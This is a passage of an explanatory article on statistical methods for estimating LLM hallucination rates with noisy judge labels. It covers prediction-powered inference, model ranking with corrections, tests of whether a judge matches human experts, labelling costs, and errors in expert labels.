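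Some evaluators only need to know whether a model's hallucination rate is below a fixed threshold. For them, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a judge's measured error rates to build a pass-or-fail test with a guaranteed limit on wrong decisions, even in small samples.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines a small, expert-labelled random sample with a much larger set that has only automatic labels. It measures the average gap between the two kinds of label on the sample, then uses that gap to correct the automatic rate on the larger set.

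Suppose the framework flags 20% of 10,000 claims. In a separate random sample of 250 claims, it flags 56 (22.4%), while experts find 34 hallucinations (13.6%). The framework's rate is 8.8 percentage points too high on the sample, so prediction-powered inference (PPI) subtracts 8.8 points from 20% to estimate a hallucination rate of 11.2%.

A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the automatic labels count:

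estimate = expert rate in the sample + λ × (flagged share in the large set − flagged share in the sample)

Setting λ = 0 uses only the expert labels, and setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI. If 28 of the 34 hallucinations are among the flagged claims, the best value of λ is about 0.46, and the estimate is 13.6 − 0.46 × 2.4, or 12.5%. The sample happens to contain slightly too many flagged claims, so the experts' 13.6% is probably a little high. Ordinary PPI overcorrects because it counts each extra flagged claim as a hallucination, when only half of the flagged claims are.

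In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that with yes-or-no labels and large samples, no standard method is more precise than PPI++ with the best λ. They also tried the methods on human votes between pairs of chatbots, using 41 to 49 human labels per pair and two judge models. The 90% intervals for a chatbot's win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI, and 76 to 96 with the correction by sensitivity and specificity.

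PPI++ clearly did better in that comparison, but it may not have been worth using. By the standard formula, the human labels alone would give intervals about 24 to 26 points wide. The judges were weak, with a J of only 0.14 in three of the six tests.

*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains how this can happen. PPI++ has to estimate λ from the same few expert labels, and the noise in that estimate can outweigh the benefit. For normally distributed scores, PPI++ beats the expert labels alone only if the correlation between automatic and expert scores is above 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of expert labels. With 49 labels, the threshold is about 0.15, roughly the correlation in the three weakest tests. *Regression for the Mean* (2024) also reports that PPI sometimes did worse than expert labels alone when there were very few of them.

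Using the same labels to choose λ and to calculate the interval also tends to make the interval too narrow. Mani and colleagues recommend choosing λ on one half of the labels, estimating the rate on the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the two estimates. This removes the bias but raises the required correlation to about 0.21.

When the correlation between the automatic flags and expert labels is high enough and automatic labels are plentiful, the share of expert labels saved is roughly the correlation squared. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) derived this rule for comparing translation systems, and the same reasoning applies to estimating a single rate. In the worked example, the correlation is about 0.57, so the framework would save about a third of the expert labels. The cardiology verifier, with an estimated recall of 39%, has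 a correlation of about 0.40 and would save only one in six.

Sampling flagged and accepted claims separately can further reduce the number of expert labels needed. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, combined this kind of sampling with prediction-powered inference (PPI) and found considerable improvements over basic PPI.

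### Ranking two models

A correction that works for one model can rank two models in the wrong order. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma's accuracy lead in percentage points, as estimated with Mistral Large as the judge.

| | Maths | Biology |
| --- | --- | --- |
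| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Sensitivity and specificity, shared by both models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Sensitivity and specificity, separate for each model | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++, separate for each model | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, the shared correction turned a lead of 5 points into a deficit of 33 (95% interval −49 to −19). The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38), so error rates measured on one model were wrong for the other. The weak point in Lee and colleagues' argument is that their correction allows the true rate to change between models but assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

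Separate labels for each model avoided the confident wrong answer. In biology, PPI++ picked the right winner, but its interval of about 6 to 24 points excluded the true lead. In maths, the two values of J were not clearly different, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a lead that it didn't have. Similar values of J are necessary for a shared correction, but they don't guarantee that it will work. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, and making weaker claims when J is low or the difference is large.

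Having experts label both models' answers to the same questions also helps, because differences in difficulty then largely cancel out. Gao and colleagues found that this paired design was generally more precise on six sets of translations. How much the automatic scores reduce the expert labelling needed then depends on how well they predict the difference between the two answers, and they may predict this much less well than each answer's quality. In a hallucination test, the evaluator would have to compare scores for whole answers, since two models rarely make the same claims.

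### Is the verifier as good as an expert?

Agreement between experts is the natural standard for labelling single claims. *ClinHallu* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used this standard for a benchmark of questions about medical images. Each model described the image, recalled the relevant medical knowledge and reasoned to an answer, and a judge model checked each stage for hallucinations. Two people with medical backgrounds then labelled a 10% sample.

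| | Two people: agreement | Two people: kappa | Judge and a person: agreement | Judge and a person: kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final answer correct | 96.2% | 0.92 | 94.0% | 0.87 |
| Hallucination in the description | 93.2% | 0.86 | 91.7% | 0.83 |
| Hallucination in the knowledge | 91.5% | 0.82 | 89.7% | 0.79 |
| Hallucination in the reasoning | 91.0% | 0.82 | 90.3% | 0.81 |

The comparison is fairer than VeriFact's because it measures the judge against individual people rather than a majority vote. The judge came within about two points of human agreement on every label.

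The kappas for reasoning are surprisingly high, though. Agreement of 91.0% gives a kappa of 0.82 only if about half of the labels are "hallucination". Across the whole benchmark, the judge found reasoning hallucinations in only about 10% of cases, and at that rate the same agreement would give a kappa of 0.50. The sample may therefore have contained far more hallucinations than the benchmark as a whole.

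The judge, the model that wrote the reference reasoning and seven of the 11 tested models all belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. Agreement averaged over all the models can't rule out that the judge scores Qwen models more leniently. Google's Gemini 3 Flash still had the highest accuracy and the lowest hallucination rates on average, so any such bias was not enough to put a Qwen model first.

Yang and colleagues had no fixed rule for how close to human agreement is close enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose one. Their test, the alt-test, needs at least three people who label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them. The evaluator leaves out one person at a time and checks, for each item, whether the model or that person agrees better with the others. Let ρₘ be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as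 the person, and ρₕ the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both. The model beats that person if ρₘ is significantly greater than

ρₕ − ε,

where ε is an allowance for the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the people are experts and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. After a statistical adjustment for running several comparisons, the model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

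This rule can fail badly when hallucinations are rare. Suppose three experts agree perfectly and flag the same 5 of 100 claims, while a model accepts all 100. Then ρₕ is 1.00 and ρₘ is 0.95, which is above the threshold of 1.00 − 0.2 = 0.80, so the model passes without finding any hallucinations. It would also pass with ε at 0.1.

Calderon and colleagues found a similar case in ratings of how consistent summaries were with their articles. People gave the top score 89% of the time, and Mistral 7B, a weak model that also gave mostly top scores, passed the test with an average ρₘ of 0.87. Other models averaged around 0.45. The paper also offers a version of the test that gives more weight to rare labels, which is better suited to hallucinations.

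*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a newer test from some of the same researchers, handles the example better. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The model passes if the test shows with 95% confidence that the replacement increases disagreement (1 − alpha) by less than 10%. In the example, a model that accepts everything would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.48 and fail. The test also works when different people label different items, as VeriFact's 25 clinicians did.

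Across 20 datasets, models passed in 35% of 201 model-dataset pairs when they reasoned step by step, and in 47% with the best prompt for each. The second figure is slightly too high, because choosing among several prompts gives a model several chances to pass. On an image dataset with known answers, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

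Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human alpha is below 0.2, because a model that answers at random can start to pass when alpha is below 0.1. Cecil and Freedman's first-round annotators had an alpha of about 0.15, so their labels would not qualify. These annotators also missed most of the known errors, so a model could match them and still miss most of those errors.

### What it costs

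VeriFact's clinicians took about two and a half minutes per label. At that rate, the 300 labels in the worked example, plus second labels for 100 of the claims, would take about 17 hours. HalluHard's students took about twice as long per claim to check research citations. At $300 an hour, the labeling would cost roughly $5,000 to $10,000, compared with about $35 for the model calls in the cardiology study.

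Fifty labelled flags can be enough to show that precision is near 50% rather than 90%, but telling two similar models apart takes far more labels. With separate random samples of claims, an evaluator would need about 3,800 expert labels per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between hallucination rates of 12% and 10%. With a framework that reduced this number by a third, the evaluator would still need about 2,600 per model.

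### Do expert labels show what is true?

All of these methods treat the expert's label as correct, so they measure consistency with experts. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by people and models limits every test based on human labels. If the experts and the verifier both learned an outdated threshold, they will both label the same false claim as true.

Expert mistakes can matter more than sampling error. If the experts in the worked example overlooked one hallucination in five and made no other mistakes, the real number of false claims would be about 155, not 124, which is outside the interval of 103 to 145. If they wrongly rejected 1% of the sound claims that the framework had accepted, about 8 of the estimated 24 missed hallucinations would actually be sound claims.

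An evaluator can estimate these error rates by mixing in claims with known answers, for example by changing a number in a sentence from the guideline and checking whether the experts notice. In Huang and colleagues' *DeepFact*, unassisted experts were right about only 60.8% of such hidden claims. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, so this gives only a rough correction. Other people can also use the recorded evidence to check a label against the source without trusting the expert. If the source is wrong, more labels from experts who rely on it won't reveal the mistake.
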